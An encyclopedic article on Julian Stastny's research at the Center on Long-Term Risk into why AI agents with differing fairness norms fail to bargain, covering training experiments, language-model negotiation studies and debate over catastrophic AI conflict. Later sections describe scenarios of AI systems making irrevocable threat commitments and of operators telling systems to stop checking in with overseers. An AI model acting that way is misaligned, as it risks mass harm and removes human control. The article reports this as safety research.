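# Julian Stastny's research on bargaining failure and conflict between AI systems at the Center on Long-Term Risk

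## The research programme Stastny joined: AI conflict and the risk of extreme suffering

Julian Stastny is a machine learning researcher who worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a British research charity. There he studied a question from bargaining theory: why AI systems that could all gain from an agreement might still fail to reach one. CLR's researchers care about this problem because very powerful AI systems might threaten one another and act on the threats, which could cause suffering on a vast scale. Stastny has published little on the subject, and he built on a research programme that his colleague Jesse Clifton had already laid out.

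Stastny took a master's degree in machine learning at the University of Tübingen, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists him on its *Team* page as a 2020 summer research fellow. During the fellowship he began the project that became *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), a workshop paper he wrote with Riché and four others about AI agents that follow different ideas of fairness. He still gave Tübingen as his affiliation on the paper, but did part of the research as an intern at CLR, according to the acknowledgments.

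By the end of 2022 Stastny belonged to CLR's Causes of Conflict Research Group, which Clifton led. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) lists four items of selected output from the group that year, none of which carries Stastny's name. This is weak evidence about how much he did, because CLR's staff leave much of their research unpublished. They do so because they consider it potentially harmful to draw attention to the worst outcomes they study, according to *CLR's Annual Report 2021* (2021). In 2024 Stastny offered to supervise CLR's summer fellows on tests for dangerous properties of AI systems, according to the *CLR Summer Research Fellowship 2024* announcement. He later moved to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, as a member of technical staff.

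### From conflict to suffering

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) exists to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. In its 2022 review, CLR described these as futures in which a significant fraction of all sentient beings live in intense misery with no way out. *CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, an overview of the group's research, defines the scale relative to the suffering one should expect in the future anyway, and requires the additional suffering to be significant by comparison. S-risks therefore differ from the risk of human extinction, which would end lives without necessarily causing suffering on this scale.

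Suffering on this scale could come about by accident, through malice or through conflict. CLR focuses mostly on conflict. It fears a scenario in which two powerful agents have opposed goals and one, the threatener, wants something that the other, the target, would rather keep. A threat works best when it concerns whatever the target most wants to prevent, which may well be the suffering of others if the target has altruistic values. The threatener therefore announces that it will cause suffering unless the target gives way. If the target gives way, it loses resources and nobody suffers. If the target has resolved never to give way and the threatener has committed itself to carrying out the threat, bargaining fails and the suffering happens.

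Clifton assigned payoffs to a game of this kind in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the research agenda that shaped the group's work. Without a threat, both sides get zero. If the target gives in to a threat, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, both sides get their worst result. The target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2, because causing harm also hurts the threatener.

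Clifton names several ways in which the argument that a rational agent would never carry out such a threat can fail. The argument is that once the target has refused, the threatener only adds to its own losses by acting. A target that sees this will refuse, and a threatener that expects the refusal will not make the threat. But an agent that meets many opponents may carry out one threat so that others believe the next. Agents trained among other agents may acquire something like the human willingness to take revenge even at a loss to oneself. People in the Ultimatum Game, for instance, turn down an unfair share of a sum of money even though refusal leaves them with nothing. An agent may also remove its own option to back down. Software might be unusually good at this, since a program could rewrite itself and let the other side inspect the result.

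A threatener intends suffering only as leverage and would prefer never to cause it, unlike someone who causes it by accident or wants it for its own sake. Better bargaining could therefore prevent the harm without changing what either side ultimately wants. The distinction between conflict and malice is not perfectly sharp, however. The Center on Long-Term Risk overview cites work on the evolution of spite, which holds that creatures can come to value harm in itself if they gain from punishing rivals or from showing that they will accept losses to win a dispute. Some ways of training AI systems might exert similar pressure.

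The same overview gives CLR's reasons for working on conflict. Its researchers believe that suffering agents cause deliberately makes up some of the largest s-risks in expectation, and that very few people outside CLR do technical work on it. They also see reason to expect progress, because preventing only the most catastrophic conflicts should be easier than also securing everything else people want from AI. They concede that general AI safety research might turn out to be the best way to prevent conflict too, and that it may be harder to prevent conflict among misaligned systems than to prevent misalignment. The overview assumes that catastrophic conflict is likely enough to matter and leaves the full argument for later. The case for the programme depends on this assumption, and researchers soon disagreed about whether well-designed AI would avoid such conflicts anyway.

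### Clifton's agenda

Clifton posted the agenda as a series in December 2019, under the name of the Effective Altruism Foundation, and CLR published it as one document in January 2020. The agenda is about how to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation among transformative AI systems, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Such failures include destructive conflict and coercion, and can also arise among people who use powerful but narrow AI tools. Clifton expected machines to differ from human bargainers in their ability to make credible commitments, to modify themselves or build successors, and to model one another.

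The part on strategy and governance concerns the world in which such systems will arrive. A single dominant actor would have nobody to fight, but Clifton doubted that this settles whether such a world is safer, because scholars of international relations have long debated which balance of power is safest. Transparency could also help or harm. It may let a country catch its rival building a doomsday device, but it also gives the rival a reason to build one, since a device that commits its owner to retaliate is only worth building if the other side can see it.

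A separate part covers credibility, the reason one party has to believe that another will do as it says. Here Clifton drew on Moshe Tennenholtz's work on programs that can read each other's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one.

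Clifton looked for peaceful bargaining strategies that rational agents would prefer to fighting. For example, an agent could make a moderate demand and commit to carrying out its threat only if the other side rejects a particular split of the prize. If both sides calculate the split by the same rule, they will agree. Clifton called the mechanism brittle because it fails when they use different rules. Another proposal is the surrogate goal, an extra goal that an agent adopts so that threateners will target something harmless instead of what it really values.

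Another part deals with contemporary AI architectures, on the view that researchers can learn something about later systems by experimenting with current ones. Clifton sketched agents that jointly maximise a welfare function, a rule that scores outcomes for the group, and punish any partner that departs from it. Stastny's 2021 experiments pursued this idea. The remaining parts cover humans in the loop, where the habits of human overseers may determine how a negotiation ends, and the foundations of rational agency. The questions about rational agency include how an agent with limited computing power should make decisions, and whether it should treat its own choice as evidence about others' choices.

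Clifton also saw a danger in the research itself. A better understanding of commitment might make threats more effective.

### Why parties fight when both would rather settle

The agenda borrows its account of conflict largely from political scientists who study war. They start from the puzzle of why countries fight when a peaceful division would leave both better off, which Clifton illustrates with a simple model. Suppose that countries A and B both want a territory worth 100. A would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each country 20. War is then worth 60 − 20 = 40 to A and 40 − 20 = 20 to B. Any peaceful division that gives A more than 40 and B more than 20 is better for both. For example, a 60–40 split leaves each country 20 better off than war.

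Economists call an outcome Pareto-optimal if no change could benefit one party without harming another. Every full division of the territory is Pareto-optimal, but war is not, because it destroys 40 of the 100. A war here is a bargaining failure, an outcome worse for both countries than some agreement they could have reached.

In a classic 1995 article, James Fearon defended three explanations for why rational states fight anyway. One was that some prizes cannot be divided. Robert Powell later answered that the countries could hold a lottery instead. If A has a 60% chance of winning the war, a lottery that gives it the whole territory with 60% probability has the same expected value, without the losses from fighting. The Effective Altruism Foundation version of the agenda states that for the lottery to work, the parties must disclose what they know about their chances and honour the draw.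 These requirements correspond to Fearon's other two explanations, private information and the inability to commit.

Private information can make both sides too confident. Suppose A has a secret weapon and puts its own chance of winning at 80%, while B has secret defences and puts its chance at 70%. A will accept nothing below 60 and B nothing below 50, which adds up to more than the whole territory. Neither can convince the other by announcing its strength, because a weak country would make the same announcement. Higher costs of war can make a deal possible again. If fighting cost each side 30, the two minimum demands would fall to 50 and 40, which together are less than the whole territory. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay proved more generally that, for a class of bargaining games in which both sides know the costs, a peaceful settlement exists if and only if war is costly enough.

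The commitment problem can arise even when both sides have complete information. Clifton explained it to a reader of the Effective Altruism Foundation series using the example of a state that expects to lose power relative to its rival. In the example above, suppose B is growing stronger and A's chance of victory will soon fall to 20%. A later war would be worth 20 − 20 = 0 to A, so B could reopen the bargain and leave A with almost nothing. B may promise not to, but nothing forces it to keep the promise. A may therefore prefer to fight now, while war is still worth 40.

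The Center on Long-Term Risk overview adds other explanations. One side may misread what the other has done and punish an offence that never took place. This nearly happened in 1983, when a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile launch and the officer Stanislav Petrov judged it a false alarm. Agents may also not want to reach an agreement, or may want to do harm. Finally, they may make incompatible commitments, which are binding demands that cannot all be met. Stastny later studied this last cause.

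### Incompatible commitments

In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Many games have more than one. Suppose A and B each demand a share of the territory, and they fight if their demands add up to more than 100 percent. If A demands 60 percent and B demands 40, neither can do better by changing its own demand, because a larger demand brings war and a smaller one gives land away. The same is true if A demands 70 percent and B demands 30. The players have to settle on the same equilibrium, but here each prefers a different one. This is called a problem of equilibrium selection.

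| Demands | A receives | B receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 60, B 40 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A 70, B 30 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| A 70, B 40 (war) | 40 | 20 | 60 |

In the last row, each country makes a demand that would be sensible if the other were playing the same equilibrium. Both know the odds and costs of war and would keep their word, but they fight because each has settled on a different agreement.

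Clifton warned that AI systems or their overseers could enter a "commitment race", in which each side hurries to bind itself before the other can. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so each has a reason to do it first, but if both do it at once they crash.

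The economist Thomas Schelling described the same trap in 1956 using the sale of a house. The buyer would pay up to $20,000 and the seller would accept as little as $16,000, so any price in between benefits both. The buyer sends an agent whose board of directors has authorised no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, and the seller knows this. The seller's best choice is now to accept $16,000, so the buyer gets the seller's lowest price by giving up the freedom to pay more. But if the seller has also made a binding commitment to take no less than $19,000, there is no sale, even though either commitment would have worked against a flexible opponent.

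Stastny, Treutlein and two colleagues quote this case at the start of *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft last updated in March 2021. They compare Schelling's bargainers to people or companies that train AI systems to act for them. Training gives each system some way of weighing its own side's goals against the other's, which they treat as an implicit commitment, much like the agent's price limit. Schelling's bargainers commit themselves on purpose to gain an advantage, but a developer might make such a commitment without noticing, by training a system on one reasonable idea of a fair deal while another developer trains on a different one.

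The strength of the comparison depends on how firmly training binds a system. Stastny and colleagues' basic model assumes that the developers deploy their systems at the same time and without talking to each other first. A developer who could easily retrain a system after a failed negotiation and try again would be more like a board of directors that can meet the next morning.

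## 2021: experiments on AI agents with incompatible ideas of fairness

Stastny and his co-authors tested the comparison with Schelling's bargainers by training small AI agents separately and then making them play one another. He, Johannes Treutlein, Maxime Riché and Jesse Clifton reported the first results in their March 2021 working draft. In November, Stastny and colleagues, now including Alexander Lyzhov and Allan Dafoe, presented an expanded version, the paper on normative disagreement, at two workshops at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Stastny is the first author of both texts, but readers can't tell from either which ideas were his, so the results should be credited to the whole group.

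### A game with several fair outcomes

Both texts centre on Bach or Stravinsky, a standard game about two people who want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Each player picks B or S without seeing the other's choice, and they gain only if they match. The group used an asymmetric version, with player 1's payoff given first:

| | Player 2 picks B | Player 2 picks S |
|---|---|---|
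| Player 1 picks B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 picks S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Matching on B and matching on S are both Pareto-optimal equilibria, but player 1 prefers B and player 2 prefers S. The paper calls a game with such a conflict over efficient agreements a bargaining problem. The players could also choose between B and S by tossing a coin they can both see, which gives them average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. If they play many rounds, they can get the same averages by taking turns.

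Welfare functions of the kind in Clifton's agenda can choose among these agreements, but different functions choose differently:

| Agreement | Payoffs | Total | Worst-off player | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pick B | 4, 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Both pick S | 2, 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Coin toss | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

The utilitarian function adds up the payoffs and favours B. The egalitarian function maximises the worst-off player's payoff and favours S. The Nash function multiplies the players' gains over no agreement and favours the coin toss. So does the Kalai-Smorodinsky function, which gives each player the same fraction of the most it could get. Player 1 could get at most 4 and player 2 at most 2, and the coin toss gives each three quarters of that.

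Theory does not settle which function is right. Stastny and colleagues list five properties that people might want from a welfare function, and each of the four functions lacks at least one. Rescaling one player's payoffs can change which outcome is best under the utilitarian and egalitarian functions. Rescaling has no effect under the Nash function, but a player can end up worse off when there is more to share. Two developers could therefore choose different functions in good faith. The researchers call the resulting clash between independently trained agents normative disagreement.

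The group considered some demands more reasonable than others. Suppose the two agreements gave the players payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). Player 2 does slightly better under the second, but the total is lower, the worse-off player gets less, and the payoffs are less equal. No impartial welfare function, meaning one that ignores which player is which, would rank the second agreement above the first.

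### Why common test games hide the problem

Researchers who train agents to cooperate have mostly tested them on games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. All four welfare functions recommend mutual cooperation in these games, so two developers with different ideas of fairness would still produce compatible agents.

Symmetric bargaining problems are harder, but they have an obvious compromise. If the two agreements in Bach or Stravinsky had payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), choosing between them with a fair coin would give each player 2.5 on average, which would be optimal under every impartial function. The players need a coin they can both see, or a substitute for it. According to the paper, one of its own training methods would fail even in the symmetric game without one.

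The usual test, self-play, also hides the problem because it pairs each agent with its training partner, and the two have had all of training to settle on an agreement. The group therefore added cross-play, in which an agent meets a partner from a separate training run.

### Two ways to train a cooperative agent

The first method was learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. It trains agents without giving them a welfare function. An ordinary learner adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff, as if its partner's strategy were fixed. A LOLA learner also estimates how its adjustment will affect what its partner learns next, and favours adjustments that steer that learning to its own advantage.

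Approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich published in 2017, explicitly defines cooperation as maximising the pair's total payoff. The designer trains one strategy to do this and another to punish. During play, the agent compares what its partner earns with what the partner would have earned by cooperating. If the partner seems to be profiting from defection, the agent punishes it for a time. Stastny's group generalised the method so that the cooperative strategy could maximise any welfare function. They tried two, total payoff alone and total payoff minus a penalty for inequality. They chose these largely because standard training methods can handle them, and did not claim that either was an especially good account of fairness.

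Stastny and colleagues give average payoffs over 40 training runs in the draft:

| Pairing in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, self-play | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, cross-play | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| amTFT, both total payoff, cross-play | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| amTFT, both inequality-averse, cross-play | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| amTFT, one of each, cross-play | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The zeros in the last row follow almost directly from the design. One agent has learned to play B and the other to play S, and neither can switch to the other's action. They do not punish each other, because amTFT does not treat the mismatch as defection.

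More surprisingly, LOLA agents from different training runs earned only about half as much together as agents did in self-play. Nearly every self-play pair settled on one of three efficient patterns (always B, always S, or alternating between them), but the pattern varied from run to run. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, LOLA agents from different runs still cooperated. Developers can therefore run into this failure without disagreeing about anything, if chance variation in training leads their agents to different conventions. This also makes LOLA a less direct test of the paper's thesis about fairness, since its agents had no standard of fairness to disagree over.

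### The asymmetric Coin Game

Because a matrix with two choices leaves little room for misunderstanding, the group built a richer environment for the November paper, in which one agent can mistake another's idea of fairness for cheating. A red agent and a blue agent move around a grid where two coins appear at a time. They can collect the Cooperation coin only by stepping onto it together. Only the agent of the matching colour can collect the Disagreement coin. The pair earns the highest total by always taking the Cooperation coin, but this benefits one agent more than the other. A welfare function that penalises inequality would let the disadvantaged agent sometimes take a Disagreement coin as compensation. In the experiments, some amTFT agents trained on total payoff treated this as defection and punished it.

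Because payoffs in different games are not comparable, Stastny and colleagues devised a common score. For each welfare function used in a game, they measured how far an outcome was from complete failure towards the best result under that function, and they kept the highest of these scores. In Bach or Stravinsky, both (4, 1) and (2, 2) score 1, while a mismatch scores 0. The score therefore does not penalize agents for following different norms, as long as they reach an outcome that some norm recommends.

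When amTFT agents with different welfare functions met in the Coin Game, the score depended on which agent had which role. The pair scored 0.12 with the total-payoff agent in the first role and the inequality-averse agent in the second, and 0.92 with the roles reversed. This is probably because norms clash only when each agent follows the one that favours itself. If the advantaged agent is willing to share and the disadvantaged agent asks for no compensation, they have no conflict. Disagreement over fairness may therefore be most harmful when it coincides with self-interest, as it often does among people.

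The LOLA results from this game add little evidence. Most runs produced fairly equal outcomes, and the researchers labelled the runs slightly closer to the highest total payoff as "utilitarian" for the comparison. Because the two sets of agents barely differed, pairing them caused little extra failure.

In the Coin Game, the group also discarded LOLA runs in which neither agent learned to collect coins. In Bach or Stravinsky, they discarded amTFT agents that had trained on total payoff but settled on S. Such an agent would have coordinated well with an inequality-averse partner and badly with another total-payoff agent, so excluding it widens the measured gap between pairs with shared norms and pairs with conflicting norms. These exclusions are reasonable for studying what happens when agents actually follow different norms, but they make the results less informative about how often developers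 who aim for a norm would succeed in instilling it.

### Agents that can change norms

The paper's remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, a strategy that can switch between norms depending on how the other party behaves. The group built one, called amTFT(W), by giving amTFT a set of acceptable welfare functions, W, instead of a single function.

The agent begins with one function from the set. If its partner departs from the expected behaviour, the agent checks whether the partner is following another function in the set. If so, it draws from the set again, possibly picking the partner's function, and keeps cooperating. It punishes only if no function in the set explains the partner's behaviour. In Bach or Stravinsky, two such agents may need several draws before they draw the same function, but they lose little in the meantime. Coordination failed only when the agents' sets had no function in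 common.

Flexibility helped in the Coin Game too. The pairing that had scored 0.12 scored 0.69 when the second agent accepted both functions and 0.91 when both agents did.

### The price of flexibility

An agent that accepts several norms invites its partner to insist on one. The draft makes this visible with a simple protocol. Before play, each agent announces which welfare functions it will accept. If the lists overlap, the agents draw a function at random from the overlap and both follow it. If the lists do not overlap, each agent falls back on its own favourite, and they mismatch. In the resulting payoffs, "total" stands for the total-payoff function and "equal" for the inequality-averse one:

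| | Player 2: total only | Player 2: equal only | Player 2: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: total only | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1: equal only | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1: either | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

When both agents are flexible, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1.5. But if player 2 is flexible, player 1 can get 4 by accepting only the norm of maximizing total payoff. Player 2 can likewise get 2 by insisting on equality when player 1 is flexible. If both insist on their own norm, both get nothing. Mutual flexibility is therefore not an equilibrium, and the choice of which norms to accept is a game of Chicken.

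Stastny and colleagues contrast this with a game in which both players care only about matching. In that game, a player never makes a mistake by announcing that any option will do, because no partner has a reason to exploit it. They also point out that the players could disagree about the random draw. Player 1 would want it to favour total payoff and player 2 would want it to favour equality, so the protocol moves part of the bargaining problem into the choice of odds.

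The paper's appendix shows that the dilemma does not come from a poorly designed protocol. Suppose player 1 uses its strategy from an equilibrium in which both play B, and player 2 uses its strategy from one in which both play S. By definition, neither player can gain by being the only one to deviate from an equilibrium. Player 1 gets 2 in the S equilibrium, so it gets at most 2 if it switches to its B strategy. Player 2 gets 1 in the B equilibrium, so it gets at most 1 if it switches to its S strategy. Both switches lead to the same pairing of B strategy against S strategy, so when each player insists on its favourite equilibrium, player 1 gets at most 2 and player 2 at most 1. They would get exactly this much if, for example, they matched on B a third of the time, matched on S a third of the time and mismatched for the rest.

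Both agreements are better than that for at least one player and worse for neither. Yet an agent cannot exceed the upper bound without becoming exploitable. If player 1's strategy gave player 2 more than 1 for insisting on S, player 2 would have no reason to accept B. The bound holds even if the agents can talk to each other. Actual payoffs can be lower. The inflexible amTFT agents got (0, 0), and the appendix contains a proof that agents which answer any departure with permanent punishment can also do very badly.

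Stastny and his co-authors acknowledge several limits. Their agents know each other's payoffs, whereas real negotiators have reasons to misrepresent what they want. The designers picked the acceptable norms by hand and hard-coded the rule for switching between them. Agents may also disagree about facts rather than fairness, which amTFT(W) does not address. The games are small enough that developers could agree on a welfare function beforehand, but the draft suggests that this would probably become intractable for complex systems. The experiments show that incompatible norms can cause bargaining failure, but do not estimate how often this would happen outside the laboratory.

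### Do language models fail in the same way?

AI agents that negotiate today are mostly language models, which learn from huge, overlapping collections of human text before any specialised training. They may therefore share conventions that the 2021 agents had to develop from scratch. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, language models still missed agreements that would have benefited everyone. But the causes were mostly different from the one Stastny's group studied, and none of these experiments trained models separately on different welfare functions and then paired them in an asymmetric game.

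The closest match is *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), which tested four open-weight models in the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, under its older name, Battle of the Sexes. Every model played every other for 50 rounds. When the models answered without reasoning first, 11 of the 12 pairings settled mostly or entirely on the option that the first player preferred. They coordinated far better than the LOLA agents did in cross-play. But that option also came first in the instructions, so the models may have coordinated on a cue in the prompt. When the models reasoned before choosing, the second player chose its own preferred option more often and coordination became less reliable.

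Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, removed such cues by randomising the names and order of the options. Across 25 models, coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85% in a group of games that included Battle of the Sexes. Cooperation in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma varied much more, from 1.5% to 71.5%, largely according to which company had trained the model. Separate training evidently leaves models with different dispositions, but these did not carry over into bargaining. In cross-play, the models typically demanded between 32% and 51% of what was on offer, whatever their level of cooperation, and demands in that range are nearly always compatible. An equal split is an obvious norm when the players' positions are alike, so this result fits the 2021 argument that symmetric games hide the problem.

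Unequal positions make bargaining harder, even between copies of one model. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), Wyse, Bustos and colleagues had pairs of identical models trade coloured chips to cross a board. On some boards, one player could finish alone while the other needed help. Without binding contracts, none of the six models achieved a result on these boards that left both players better off than if they had made no deal. Enforceable contracts that specified which moves each player would provide chips for raised the weaker player's average reward by 68%, but did not significantly help the stronger one. Part of the difficulty was that players could break their promises, a commitment problem also found in the study of war. The models may also have failed to recognise good deals.

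*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) reports failures that seem to result from poor anticipation of the other side. Three copies of a model represented three groups, and one of them proposed a plan that needed everyone's vote. Two of the four plans benefited all three groups, but the proposer usually chose a plan that was better for its own group and harmed another, whose representative then voted it down. Only 6 of 60 games ended in an agreement that benefited everyone, although a proposer choosing at random would have picked such a plan about half the time. When the proposer could see how many groups each plan would benefit, the number rose to 31. Incompatible norms cannot have been the obstacle, since showing the proposer this count prevented many of the failures.

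The tradeoff between robustness and exploitability has a clearer parallel in language models. Models that haven't been trained to bargain tend to be accommodating. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), they negotiated cautiously and accepted most offers. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found that five models closed at least 97.5% of deals when each played both buyer and seller. The researchers then trained a smaller model to maximise its own profit. In one set-up, the trained seller got an untrained buyer to pay more, on average, than the goods were worth to it. When they trained the model in both roles at once, it closed fewer deals with itself and lost up to 14% of the available gains. As in the draft's payoff table, insisting on better terms helps an agent whose partner is flexible but reduces the total gains when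 both insist. In this experiment, though, the insistence came from ordinary profit-seeking, and neither side was defending a principle of fairness.

Researchers have also begun to give language models explicit, differing ethical frameworks. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), agents negotiated over how to allocate resources, and some were aligned with a framework such as utilitarianism or prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worst off. An agent aligned with one framework did not consistently achieve the best result by that framework's measure, partly because its partner had leanings of its own. The 2021 agents, by contrast, always followed their welfare functions. If language models follow their assigned frameworks only loosely, they may be less likely to deadlock over fairness, but their developers will also have less control over which norm prevails.

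## 2021 to 2022: is conflict between AI systems a risk of its own?

In 2021 and 2022, CLR's researchers tried to show that intent alignment might not be enough to prevent ruinous conflict between AI systems. An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants, and much research on the dangers of advanced AI concerns this property. If aligned systems would also avoid ruinous conflict, research on bargaining would add little to research on alignment.

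### Why aligned systems might still fight

Stefan Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), written for CLR, uses the Cuban Missile Crisis to argue that aligned AI systems could still come into conflict. The American and Soviet governments would both have considered total nuclear war a moral catastrophe, so in this respect each was roughly aligned with human values. They still came close to war, although each would probably have preferred complete surrender to it. Alignment would rule out such a crisis only if both sides had identical goals and both knew it, which is unlikely when different developers build systems for different people.

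Torges doubts that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev would have been safe. They would still have had to choose among several efficient agreements, and intelligence alone does not determine which one to pick. They would also have needed compatible beliefs about things they could not observe, such as whether the other was bluffing. The standard solution for games with private information assumes that the players start from the same probabilities and know that they do. Separately trained AI systems may not meet this assumption, because their starting beliefs could depend on random settings at the start of training or on which opponents they happened to meet. Experience may not correct these beliefs if opponents have reasons to hide what they know.

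A system might also refuse a deal that is better than war because it is committed to rejecting unfair offers, as people often do in the Ultimatum Game. It could acquire this commitment by imitating people or through training that resembles evolution. A system that accepted every offer would avoid war, but few developers would want to deploy one so easy to exploit. One could object that real opponents can fight a limited war and then negotiate again, but Torges replies that very destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments might make that impossible.

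Torges expects such clashes mostly between independently developed systems, and compares their training to being raised in different cultures. In the Ultimatum Game, the average offer from Western university students is usually 42–48% of the money, while Joseph Henrich and colleagues found averages from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. People also tend to cooperate less with members of other cultures than with their own, but this could be due to distrust of strangers rather than different ideas of fairness.

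The work by Stastny and colleagues gives the argument a clearer example of failure without misalignment. Their total-payoff and inequality-averse agents each followed a defensible norm, as their designers intended, but earned nothing when paired. However, most of the 2021 agents could not foresee the mismatch or revise their norms when it occurred, so the experiments cannot show that highly capable systems would fail in the same way. Torges has to rely on argument for that claim.

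### Why developers might have to act first

AI systems may not be able to solve this problem themselves, even if they become far better negotiators than people. Training may already have fixed a system's idea of an acceptable deal, either by accident or because its developer wanted an advantage. Any method for choosing between two ideas of fairness will also favour one side, so the systems would have to bargain over the method, and then over how to choose a method. Torges grants that advanced systems might reason their way to a rule that both find acceptable, but he sees no guarantee that training would make them willing to do so.

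Developers may find agreement easier because they cannot easily tell which arrangement will favour their own system, but they can tell that a catastrophic war would be bad for everyone. In the asymmetric game from Stastny's paper, for example, if neither developer knows which player its system will be, each expects an average of 2.5 from matching on B and 2 from matching on S, so both choose B. Once they learn their positions, they disagree again. Developers would therefore have to agree early, and one that already expects to be in the stronger position has less reason to do so.

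Torges adds that people fear losses and are fairly insensitive to the size of enormous gains, which should make them care more about avoiding catastrophe than about winning the best terms. He also cites Oran Young, a scholar of international institutions, who argued that negotiators tend to explore possible deals when they do not know the limits of what they could gain, and to turn sooner to threats and commitments when they do.

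The developers could make their systems compatible, for example by training them on the same welfare function, or they could build one system together. A joint system would remove bargaining between systems, so Torges considered it the better outcome from an altruistic point of view. But it would require rival teams to merge, and he knew of no case in which organisations had merged to solve a coordination problem. An agreement on compatible features would be easier to maintain, because a developer that departed from it alone would only harm itself.

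Reaching the agreement is harder. If one developer is clearly ahead, the other can adapt to its choice. In a close race, each may lock in its design before seeing the other's. If they release a series of versions, each may hold out, hoping the other gives way. Coordination is therefore most likely when one developer has a large lead, but that developer might come to dominate anyway, leaving little to bargain over.

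### The case for relying on alignment

On 31 March 2021, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch posted *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which describes disasters that many systems bring about together. In one story, two countries set their detection systems to retaliate automatically with all-out annihilation. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a longer story, automated organisations trade and expand until they have used up the land, water and oxygen that people need. Several researchers objected that capable systems serving their operators should see a ruinous war coming and help to prevent it.

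Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, objected that the automated businesses in Critch's stories were simply misaligned with their own users. She also suggested that people with aligned systems could ask them to design more cooperative ones. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked why an aligned AI chief executive would not warn its board about what was happening, though he agreed that alignment does not guarantee success in bargaining. Critch answered that competing boards might tell their systems to stop checking in with them, even though each board wished the others would not do the same. He saw their failure to agree on slowing down as the problem to solve.

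Carl Shulman, who also studies risks from advanced AI, argued that a few great powers could stop such a race. Superintelligent advisers would tell their leaders that conflict or uncontrolled AI was likely to kill them, and the leaders would have the motive and the power to act. Shulman thought the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, but he expected reasonably good alignment to remove most of the danger.

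In a forum comment collected in *All of JesseClifton's Comments + Replies*, Clifton offered a counterexample in which leaders hand military decisions to AI systems because they mistakenly believe the systems are extremely competent at making them. The systems sincerely recommend hair-trigger commitments, and the leaders agree. Something sets off the commitments, and the war moves too fast for people to intervene. At every step, the leaders and their systems think they are doing what is best for their own side.

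Shulman found it implausible that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems, because an AI powerful enough to receive that authority should be reasonably good at forecasting the danger. Bargaining problems could still lead to mutual destruction, but the leaders should have had a realistic estimate of the odds beforehand. Clifton was less sure, because leaders who see a system excel at other tasks may assume that it also bargains well, and competition may discourage them from checking. If they can judge its competence accurately, that may be because earlier research on cooperation gave them the tests they needed.

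Accurate forecasts would reduce the danger but might not remove it. In the negotiation game from the draft by Stastny and colleagues, each player can insist on its favourite norm or accept either. In one equilibrium, each player insists with a probability of one in three. Both know that they will fail to agree one time in nine, but neither can do better by changing its own odds. If each player lost 100 when they failed to agree, instead of getting nothing, the chance of failure in this equilibrium would fall to about 1 in 21,000. The calculation supports Shulman's argument when both sides understand what they stand to lose and can still back down, but in Clifton's story the systems misjudge the danger and have already bound themselves.

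In a later comment, Clifton accepted that people could leave much of the thinking about AI cooperation to highly capable AI assistants. But he did not trust the first such assistants and their overseers to reason clearly about commitments unless researchers had done preparatory work. He also thought that less of the effort to reduce existential risk should go to cooperation than to alignment.

### When conflict research could make a difference

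Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni examined the disagreement more systematically in a 2022 series of posts, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with broad abilities comparable to or beyond people's. Stastny commented on drafts but was not an author.

Capable agents will avoid conflict by default if conflict is costly by their own standards and any agent able to wage it is also able to avoid it. Either condition can fail. A spiteful agent might value its rival's losses so highly that no peaceful agreement would be better for it than war. An agent that wants peace might be unable to secure it.

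If the obstacle is private information or a lack of trust, agents could in principle overcome it by revealing what they know and binding themselves to a deal. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni identify two difficulties with this. The technology that makes it possible may be risky to adopt early in a period of rapid AI development, since an agent that opens itself to inspection, for instance, could reveal a weakness to a rival. There may also be basic computational limits on how well one complex system can verify another.

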